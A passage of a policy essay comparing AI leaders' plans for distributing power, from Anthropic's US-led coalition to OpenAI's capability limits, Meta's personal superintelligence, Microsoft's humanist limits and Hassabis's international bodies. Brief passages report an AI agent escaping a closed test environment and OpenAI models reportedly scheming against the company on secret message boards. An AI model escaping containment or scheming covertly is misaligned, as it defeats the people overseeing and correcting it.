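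In Anthropic's good scenario, a small number of companies are at the frontier, and all "are based in the US." This is narrower than a coalition of democracies. The allies help to make the chips, buy American AI and take part in setting international norms. They would have wide access to AI and a share of the gains, but the power to build the best models or switch them off would lie in one country. The centre of power looks more like the single state that scholars of polarity describe than like Amodei's bloc.

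The leading companies outside China were already American, and nothing in Anthropic's recommendations would stop a French or Japanese company from catching up. The allies would also have some leverage, because American companies could not get enough advanced chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Still, in the scenario Anthropic presents as a success, only the United States is at the frontier. Amodei's proposal the following month that members share chips freely would give the allies a better chance of building frontier models themselves.

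### No finish line, but a closing window

Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line. But it also writes that the chance to lock in a lead may not last long, that people may look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and that policymakers' decisions that year will determine the future of transformative AI. It is hard to see why one year should matter so much if the competition has no end.

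Anthropic answers that advantages compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and so get more out of every chip. As AI does more of the research, this cycle speeds up. Missing an opportunity in 2026 would then matter far more than missing the same one later, even if the race has no finish line.

If the compounding is strong enough, however, the early leader stays ahead permanently. If it is weak, China can catch up later, and democracies can recover from a mistake made in 2026. Anthropic needs a lead that lasts long enough for democracies to set the rules but is not permanent. A lead of 12 to 24 months might fit, but in the good scenario the lead is also growing.

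The timing of the window depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei's 2025 essay gave 2026 or 2027 as most likely, and ChinAI treats Anthropic's use of 2028 as a postponement. The dates are compatible, since Anthropic says only that it expects transformative AI by 2028. A real delay would give China time to build its own chip industry before the decisive years. Amodei says he would oppose selling China chips even if AI were delayed, arguing that China is determined to make its own and American chips would only help it in the meantime. But if controls can hold China back for only a few years, a long enough delay would let it catch up before there was any powerful AI to extend the lead.

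## OpenAI's two themes, wide access and American leadership

OpenAI has argued for both wide access and American leadership since at least 2018. In July 2024, Altman called for an American-led coalition to hold the lead in AI, almost three months before Amodei did. Less than a year later, Altman wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any one country.

### Alignment first, then everyone

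In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues for wide distribution on the grounds that society can learn from its mistakes. He expects people to make plenty of them with superintelligence, and some things to "go really wrong", but he thinks society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". When many people use a technology, many can notice what is wrong with it and try something else. He cites as a precedent the industrial revolution, after which people found new kinds of work.

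He also has an economic reason. He expects robots to build more robots, and data centres eventually to build more data centres, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity it runs on. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also thinks the world will get rich fast enough to consider policies it never could before. Anyone without access to superintelligence would presumably miss much of that new wealth.

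People can learn from mistakes only if they notice them and can recover from them. Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Billions of people have used such feeds for years, and by his account they are still misaligned. That is a good reason to put alignment first, because alignment is supposed to remove the faults that wide use would not correct.

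Amodei's coalition would secure a lead first and then share the benefits with countries that accept its political terms, while Altman makes sharing depend on solving alignment. Amodei worries that a rival will use powerful AI to dominate everyone else, whereas *The Gentle Singularity* does not mention a rival. If the Chinese government built superintelligence while American companies were still working on alignment, Altman's second step, wide access, might come too late to prevent the concentration of power he fears. Under Amodei's plan, the coalition could win its lead before anyone knew how to make the technology safe, but he argues that the lead would allow more time for safety work.

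Meeting Altman's condition also takes more than technical work, because someone has to find out what people collectively want. He urges the world to start discussing that question soon but offers no procedure for answering it.

In practice, OpenAI starts the second step before finishing the first. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defends "iterative deployment", releasing one level of capability at a time so that society can adjust to each. He writes that OpenAI discovered this strategy after hesitating to release the parameters of GPT-2, an early language model, because of a worry he now calls misplaced. The two-step order therefore applies to superintelligence, not to the models OpenAI sells today.

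Even for superintelligence, the steps have begun to overlap. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, list an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals. They expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also think they will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, which means OpenAI would have to build very capable AI to learn how to make it safe.

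### What OpenAI promised to distribute

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

OpenAI soon changed its promise from distributing AI to distributing AI's benefits. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, it wrote of distributing those benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, though it still wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly (Fortune, 2026). It made the same promise about the benefits of AGI on an early version of its *Mission* page, from a time when it had 60 researchers and engineers. The change is large because distributing AI gives people access and perhaps some control, whereas a laboratory could distribute benefits such as medicines or money while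 keeping its models to itself.

OpenAI kept the second version in its 2018 *Charter*, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. It also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The word "unduly" allows for some concentration of power, and the promise about influence implies that OpenAI might have a good deal of influence.

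The Charter also promised that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, which would have reduced the number of companies at the frontier. So in 2018, OpenAI considered one well-intentioned project safer than a race between several. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) pointed out that Altman left this promise out of the new principles he published in April 2026. He has since relied more on competition to keep power spread out.

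In May 2023, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that, within ten years, AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They thought the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, to supervise the companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes their proposal that, for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment.

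They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate their work and research into making superintelligence safe. They did not propose stopping its development. According to The Decoder, they reasoned that doing so would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. An inspectorate would leave several companies and states building AI but give one body a say over all of them. It would be far from a singleton, because its authority would cover only one technology, but the power to restrict deployment in both the United States and China would make it stronger than most international organisations.

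In two later essays, Altman focused less on supervising AI and more on supplying enough of it. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he argued that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fought wars over and mostly rich people used. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he worried that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and suggested a possible "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. On this view, building data centres is a way to prevent inequality. He drew this connection in *Our principles*, where he attributed OpenAI's huge purchases of compute to its belief in universal prosperity. The company also hopes to make money from that compute.

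### The coalition Altman proposed first

OpenAI's theme of American leadership is nearly as old as its Charter. Clark (2018) testified to Congress for OpenAI and made recommendations that he said would let the United States lead the development of AI, and so "coordinate the global response" to it. He appended the Charter, which OpenAI had just published, so the case for American leadership and the promise to benefit all of humanity appeared in one document. Clark later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, which may help explain why the two companies' arguments are similar.

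Altman made the case much more forcefully in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would build an AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it", or authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen and extend their power (cited in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He said there was "no third option" and thought America was ahead but far from certain to stay there.

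In the passage that OODA Loop (2024) reproduced, Altman predicted that authoritarian leaders would keep a close hold on AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits, force companies to share users' data, and develop new cyberweapons and ways to spy on their own citizens. He therefore thought wide access depended on American leadership. The argument is weaker than it looks, because China's leading companies have released many open-weight models that anyone can download. A government may keep its best military systems to itself while letting its companies release other models.

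Altman's plan had four parts:

- **Security:** American companies would protect their models and data centres so that, in words that Lockwood, in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, quotes, "our coalition maintains the lead".
- **Infrastructure:** the country would build many more data centres and power plants.
- **Commercial diplomacy:** the government would set clear rules for export controls and foreign investment in AI.
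- **Norms:** the world would need new institutions to guide how countries develop and use AI, perhaps modelled on ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names.

Like Altman's plan, Amodei's entente strategy calls for an American-led coalition that keeps its lead in AI, controls exports and hopes to spread the benefits. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) also quotes Altman saying that the democratic world needs to "win". But none of Altman's four parts calls for military superiority or offers opponents the benefits of AI if they stop competing. Altman treats open access as something that makes the democratic side democratic, whereas Amodei treats it partly as a reward. Aschenbrenner proposed such a coalition before either chief executive, publishing a fuller version a month before Altman.

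OpenAI moved closer to Amodei's position in its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration on the US AI Action Plan. It proposed sorting countries into tiers for export controls. Countries that committed to democratic principles for AI could get the easiest access to American technology, while China and a small group of countries aligned with its ruling party would be barred from "democratic" AI systems. Access would depend on a government's politics, much as in the entente.

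Two months later, the company started a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and so support American leadership. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, yet its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Amodei's 2026 entry conditions would probably exclude such a state unless it changed how it governs.

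The choice suggests that OpenAI cared more about whether a partner sides with the United States than about how the partner treats its citizens. The deal also separates access from control, because the host gets a data centre and plenty of AI for its people while OpenAI continues to train the models and decide how they behave. The host still has some leverage, since it could threaten to cut the power or seize the chips.

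### Concentrated power and shared wealth in 2026

In April 2026, Altman described a different choice from the one he had presented in the *Washington Post*. *Our principles* contrasts a future in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. The danger now comes from companies like his own rather than from an authoritarian government. Altman promised to resist this concentration of power by giving everyone access and by making sure that democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, settle the key decisions about AI. He did not say which decisions or processes he meant.

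Altman and Pachocki went further in June. They opposed the concentration of power among companies, governments or individuals, and wrote that "many people, companies, communities, and countries" should be able to build AI, benefit from it and hold power. Read literally, this means sharing control, access and gains, and letting many countries build AI. They also want everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI".

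A personal AGI would give its user little influence over the next generation of models. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI systems that do AI research will determine the pace of progress. OpenAI plans to build such a system, but Altman and Pachocki do not say who else could use it. If they are right about its importance, a few companies could still decide what comes next, even if everyone has a capable assistant.

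OpenAI also expects wealth to spread mainly through access to AI. Altman thinks people with easy-to-use AI and plenty of compute will find new ways to create value. He adds that governments may have to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can take part. He and Pachocki want everyone to have the chance of a "meaningful share" in the resulting prosperity, but they do not say how large that share would be or who would pay for it.

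The company had published more detailed policy ideas in early April, comparing the scale of the change to the New Deal. Fortune (2026) reported mixed reactions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the document a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses of AI. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were backing a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly rules.

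In an August interview, Altman again warned about concentrated power, saying that people should "deeply control the future". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported his fear that a handful of companies or people would leave everyone else without a say. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took his comments as a reference to Amodei. That may be right, but Altman had been making the same argument since April without aiming it at a particular rival.

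In October, Altman discussed with his staff three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that summarised the report, gives the details. The first proposal is an international regulator like the IAEA. The second, which Altman named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, is a merger of the main laboratories. In the third, which he named after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company gets so far ahead that it can stop all the others. Altman preferred the first and firmly rejected the third.

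All three would concentrate some control. The regulator would leave several companies building AI but give one body the authority to hold them back. Altman and Pachocki had said in June that an international organisation should make it possible to slow development when needed. The merger would leave a single builder. The dominant company could become something close to Bostrom's singleton if it used its advantage to govern as well as to disable its competitors. Altman seems willing to accept a central body that can stop AI development if this avoids having a single builder.

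He also told his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind while it waited for others to coordinate. Every leading company could say the same, so a promise to slow down unilaterally means little. OpenAI therefore began to look for a limit that all of them could accept.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limit should rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable, and a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

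The proposal changes the 2025 plan, in which Altman wrote as if solving alignment would clear the way for cheap and widespread superintelligence. He and Brockman now warn that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under the proposal, alignment is still necessary but no longer enough to decide when to distribute superintelligence or how much of it to build.

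Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a careful company does not lose to a reckless one. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they say the pause had "a real competitive cost".

Constantin notes that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Faisal adds that they give governments no role, although Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. Altman may still support public oversight. He had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September, and Axios reported that by July he, Amodei and Hassabis had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI. But the voluntary limit is much weaker than the inspectorate proposed in 2023.

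The proposed measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Before any further training, developers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each piece of a word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

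Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested this measure on 22 November and published OpenAI's figures. He argued that most methods in modern AI only make use of an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text. If so, tracking how well models predict text is a way to track the source of their capability. He acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

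Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders, published the company's own loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on it.

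Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. In Anthropic's figures, as reported by the Japanese news site oaoage (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. In the same figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced of the two.

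A company could also change its figure by training or testing the model differently. If it were not allowed to lower the loss further, it would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall, not how low they are.

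An estimate from open-weight models suggests that a limit on perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability rose about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to find improvements elsewhere. The estimate supports Kaplan's objection, but a limit that could halve the speed of AI progress would still be a large intervention.

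A shared limit would also affect how power is distributed, because the companies that accepted it would be held at about the same level and none could pull far ahead. But if only American companies accepted it, Chinese developers would have time to catch up. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier and become broadly available. The limit would therefore reduce the lead that Altman in 2024 wanted the coalition to keep, unless China joined it or could not get enough chips to take advantage of the delay.

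### Many users, several companies and an uncertain number of states

OpenAI's position is clearest on users and companies. Altman wants everyone to have access to very capable AI, and he and Brockman argue that competition between companies gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Altman rejects a world with one dominant company. He also appears to want many AI systems, judging by the title of a late October podcast interview, "Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence" (noted in Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*).

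OpenAI's texts differ on how power would be divided among states. The *Washington Post* article and the 2025 submission describe a unipolar world in Amodei's sense, with one coalition staying ahead of its rivals. *The Gentle Singularity* and the June 2026 plan describe power spread over many countries. The 2023 proposal for an inspectorate doesn't specify how many states would lead, but it places all of them under an international body.

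The differences partly follow the audience. In Washington's main newspaper, Altman wrote about beating authoritarian governments, and OpenAI did the same in its advice to the White House. On his own blog and the company's website, where his readers include customers and employees all over the world, he wrote about spreading power. He may also have changed his mind between 2024 and 2026, and in *Our principles* he says OpenAI expects to update its positions as it learns more.

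The texts can also be consistent if the coalition is meant to lead only during the transition, with wide distribution afterward. This sequence is close to Amodei's but adds a technical test before the benefits are distributed. It would require the United States to let other countries, eventually including China, build systems as good as its own. Altman has not said when that should happen or who would decide.

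## Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind on personal AI, limited AI and international institutions

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also wants everyone to have superintelligence, but he is more interested than Altman in who decides what it works on. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, worries more about whether people will stay in charge of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants countries and companies to cooperate as the technology arrives. He and Suleyman founded DeepMind with Shane Legg in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014.

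### A superintelligence for each person

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He did not name them, though OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in similar terms. He wanted instead to give each person a superintelligence that knows them well and helps with whatever they want to do. He argued that prosperity, science and culture have always advanced through people pursuing their own aspirations. As an example, he wrote that 90% of people were farmers two hundred years ago, and that technology gradually freed most of them to choose something else.

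Zuckerberg rejects an arrangement in which people would receive some of the gains from AI but have no say in what it does. His own proposal would let them choose its tasks, but they would have only part of the control, because Meta would still train the models, set their limits and be able to switch them off. OpenAI's "personal AGI", announced almost a year later, divides control in much the same way.

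Zuckerberg had offered developers more in July 2024, when Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that publishing models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Developers could adapt a model, run it on their own machines and keep using it even if the supplier changed its terms. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix sold by big companies.

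He also answered the objection that open models would help China, arguing that closing them would not work. America's adversaries are good at espionage, he said, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not easily prevent the theft. He expected that a few large companies and hostile governments would then have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. He preferred an open system in which leading American companies worked closely with their government and its allies to help them benefit first.

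Two days later, Altman argued in the *Washington Post* that the same danger was a reason to improve security. Even if Zuckerberg was right about theft, a spy who steals one model does not also get the next, whereas open release gives every developer each new version. Neither theft nor open release supplies the chips needed to run millions of copies, so Zuckerberg's argument is not a reason to oppose export controls, which he later supported.

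### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, contains a much fuller theory. He had made a shorter case two weeks earlier in the *Wall Street Journal*, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single benevolent superintelligence. People's values conflict, so any such system would have to favor some people's values over others', and no technical advance can change that. He would rely instead on a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another.

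He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is now, because litigants often have unequal skills and resources. He makes the same argument about computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems.

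The lawyer example works only if everyone's lawyer is about equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to sell additional compute through an auction. Zuckerberg expects the auction to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people are willing to pay, so a rich litigant could still buy a lawyer that thinks longer.

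He also wants power to be unequal in security, with the police and armed forces having more compute than criminals and, in some cases, better models. He proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can repair important systems before the public gets access. He presents this as a way to protect the country without delaying anyone's access. It would also give the government a regular head start over its citizens, which is in tension with his fear of government tyranny.

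The main protection he offers against such tyranny is privacy. He promises a mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell their agents. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) pointed out that Meta's existing policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with the service, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode.

Zuckerberg also wants a balance of power among AI systems, with many agents serving different people and several frontier companies whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could check them. Platformer objected that he was redefining AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, when companies may not be able to control their systems at all. It cited a group of OpenAI models that had reportedly schemed against the company for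 months on secret message boards. Even if many agents kept one another's owners in check, they could all share a fault that no owner can correct.

Zuckerberg replies to this kind of worry by arguing that people will not trust an agent with their private lives unless it acts in their interests. If billions of people use such agents and scrutinise them, he reasons, alignment to individuals must have been solved. Social media feeds count against this argument, because they are widely used and Altman cites them as an example of misaligned AI. Meta runs several of the largest. Wide use shows that people find a product worth having, but Zuckerberg needs it to show that the product acts in their interests.

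He recognises that recursive self-improvement is a bigger problem for his position. He thinks any company that refuses to let AI improve itself will fall behind. A self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. He hopes several companies will reach this point at about the same time. He also wants Meta, other frontier companies and cloud providers to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals.

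His figure shows why that may not be enough. If a self-improving system had a tenth of the world's compute and became 100 times as efficient while all other AI stayed the same, it would have about 11 times the effective compute of everyone else combined. Even with most of the chips, the public could have very little of the intelligence unless companies quickly applied each discovery to the models that serve ordinary users, which Zuckerberg does not say they would have to do.

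### An American lead with open models

Zuckerberg wants the United States and its allies to lead, rather than the same balance between states. In the American leadership section of Meta's August essay, he writes that the leading nations will determine how widely democratic values, prosperity and security spread. He supports continued export controls on chips and opposes any policy that delays American releases, even by a month. Since competitors copy new ideas within months, he considers a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". This world is unipolar in Amodei's sense, though the lead could be far shorter than the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario.

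He does not explain why rivalry should keep companies honest but not countries. He may think a democratic country is safer without a rival because its citizens and institutions check its power, which would fit the rest of the essay. His plan would then depend heavily on the quality of American democracy.

Zuckerberg and Amodei agree about chips but disagree about models. Anthropic wants a law against distillation attacks, whereas Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and thinks American open models cannot lead without it. He wants American models to win by being better, and would let Americans use Chinese open models because he thinks a ban would leave people with worse AI and centralise the technology.

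He expects most people to gain from AI by using it to invent things and start businesses, and he predicts more employment over time. He offers no general payment or public share in the wealth, but he promises local jobs and investment in public services in places with Meta data centres. He reports that tax revenue from Meta's investment in Richland Parish, Louisiana, gave teachers a $50,000 bonus in 2026.

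### What Meta has published

Meta began releasing its Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023. In the July 2025 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might release fewer open models.

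In April 2026, Meta kept the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, private. The model was Meta's first in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, and did well on some health tests but less well at coding. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would also include open models.

Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, with the August essay. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

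When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it already had a better model to sell. It had launched Muse Wonder three days earlier. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the Wonder series as the company's most capable. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's computers but cannot download it. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

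Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasted this policy with Zuckerberg's warning about competitors who keep their most powerful models secret. The two are compatible if selling access counts as sharing a model, and Zuckerberg's phrase about companies keeping models "for themselves" can be read that way. But in 2024 he argued for developers' freedom to run and alter a model without depending on its supplier, and Muse Wonder does not give them that freedom.

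Muse Spark Open does give them a good deal of it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which most households can't afford but a university department or a small company could. Meta cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running. It has added safety training to the open version, and its licence limits some commercial uses, though many developers can use the model for free.

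Kitson also reports that Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome foreign organisations adopting the model's core principles. Wang wants the centre of open development to remain in the United States. In practice, Meta shares control over models somewhat behind its best and keeps control of the newest. Other countries get capable AI they can run themselves, while the companies training the strongest models keep their lead. There is some competition from elsewhere, including from Mistral, a French company that has released a trillion-parameter open-weight model.

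Control within Meta is still concentrated. Zuckerberg wrote that no one person, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This is a real check on everyday decisions, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

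### Suleyman's limits

Zuckerberg wants to distribute superintelligence widely, while Suleyman questions what kind anyone should build. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) distinguishes containment, which means securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. Suleyman argues that a system that keeps improving would need both forever, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how to guarantee this.

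He therefore proposes "humanist superintelligence", AI that usually works in one field, has limited autonomy and stays subordinate to people. Everyone who wanted one would have a cheap AI companion. Medical systems would make expert diagnosis available everywhere, and other systems would help produce plentiful clean energy. Suleyman expects these narrower systems to deliver almost all the benefits of AI and to be easier to contain.

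Suleyman's best evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, which makes the comparison less impressive. More importantly for his argument, MAI-DxO got its best results by coordinating copies of OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. If a specialised product depends on a general model, limiting the product does not remove the need to control the model, and the company that trains the model keeps its power.

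Suleyman has said he would accept the drawbacks of these limits. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. A month later, Suleyman promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025). He did not say who would decide when a system had reached this point.

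In September 2026, Microsoft turned the idea into rules for its models with a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page code will guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Two of its main requirements are that a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

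Suleyman's essay is about power between people and machines, and he says very little about power between states. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI and names no country or bloc that should lead. He wants "meaningful coordination across companies and governments", but proposes no institution to organise it. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he described the chip supply chain as a choke point that could be used to slow AI development and gain time. He is therefore not against using it, but he doesn't say in the 2025 essay who should.

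Suleyman's humanist superintelligence could therefore exist whether one government owned every system or fifty governments each owned some, since people would control AI in both cases. A machine that always accepts human control will also accept a dictator's, unless another rule prevents it. Amodei has the same worry about AI that replaces soldiers and police. Suleyman's limits on autonomy would help a little, because an army of drones that needs a person to approve each attack requires more people to cooperate than a fully autonomous one.

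Suleyman would give people wide access to AI, through companions and medical advice, and share the gains from cheaper energy and better health. Control would stay with the companies that build the systems and whoever regulates them. This arrangement depends on other developers accepting similar limits. Suleyman recognises that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. If they did, power would move to the companies or countries that had refused those limits.

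### Hassabis's international institutions

Hassabis has proposed the kind of institutions that Suleyman leaves out. In October 2023, he told the *Guardian* that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for policymakers. They might later add an international laboratory for AI safety and a body to audit AI systems.

By 2025, he was calling for three bodies to deal directly with AGI. One would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and run, and would have researchers from different countries work together on the last steps towards AGI. Another would monitor unsafe projects, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third would be a sort of technical United Nations, through which many countries could influence how people use and deploy the systems. He told *TIME* in April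 2025 that international standards and cooperation kept him up at night, because AGI might be only five to ten years away and he was not sure society was ready.

These bodies would spread control more widely than anything Zuckerberg or Suleyman proposes, since governments without a frontier company would have a say. They could also reduce the number of AI developers. If the shared laboratory did the most advanced work and inspectors stopped everyone else from doing it, AI development would have one centre with many owners. Such an organisation might come close to a singleton if AGI gave it the means to control much else, but Hassabis has described a research collaboration, not a government.

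Altman's "Hassabis" option, a merger of the main laboratories, is narrower than CERN. Nearly all of those laboratories are American, so merging them would concentrate development without giving other countries a role. CERN's members are states, and its European founders set it up partly to do research together that none could afford alone.

Hassabis also wrote, in a February 2025 post on Google's blog with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at the company, that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. On the same day, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

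Hassabis and Manyika proposed much less than Amodei's entente strategy. They did not call for military superiority, for denying chips to rivals, or for making AI's benefits a reward for political support. Their position is easy to reconcile with the inspection body, which could examine projects in both leading and trailing countries. It is harder to reconcile with a shared laboratory. If China were a member, its scientists would learn what everyone else learned and the democracies would soon lose their lead. If China were excluded, the laboratory would look a lot like the coalition's own research centre, and China would have little reason to admit the inspectors.

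Hassabis expects "radical abundance" if AI goes well. In June 2025, he told Steven Levy of *WIRED* that abundance could remove some causes of conflict. If AI helped make fusion power work, for example, countries short of water could afford to desalinate seawater and would no longer have to compete for rivers. Levy answered that rich countries already have enormous abundance and do not share it fairly. Two months later, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the gains from AI would have to be distributed fairly but that this was more of a political question.

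In 2022, DeepMind published the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins, which scientists anywhere can use for free. This shared the product of an AI system very widely and left DeepMind in control of what it built next. Money, energy and medicine would be harder to share fairly, because giving them to one person usually leaves less for others.

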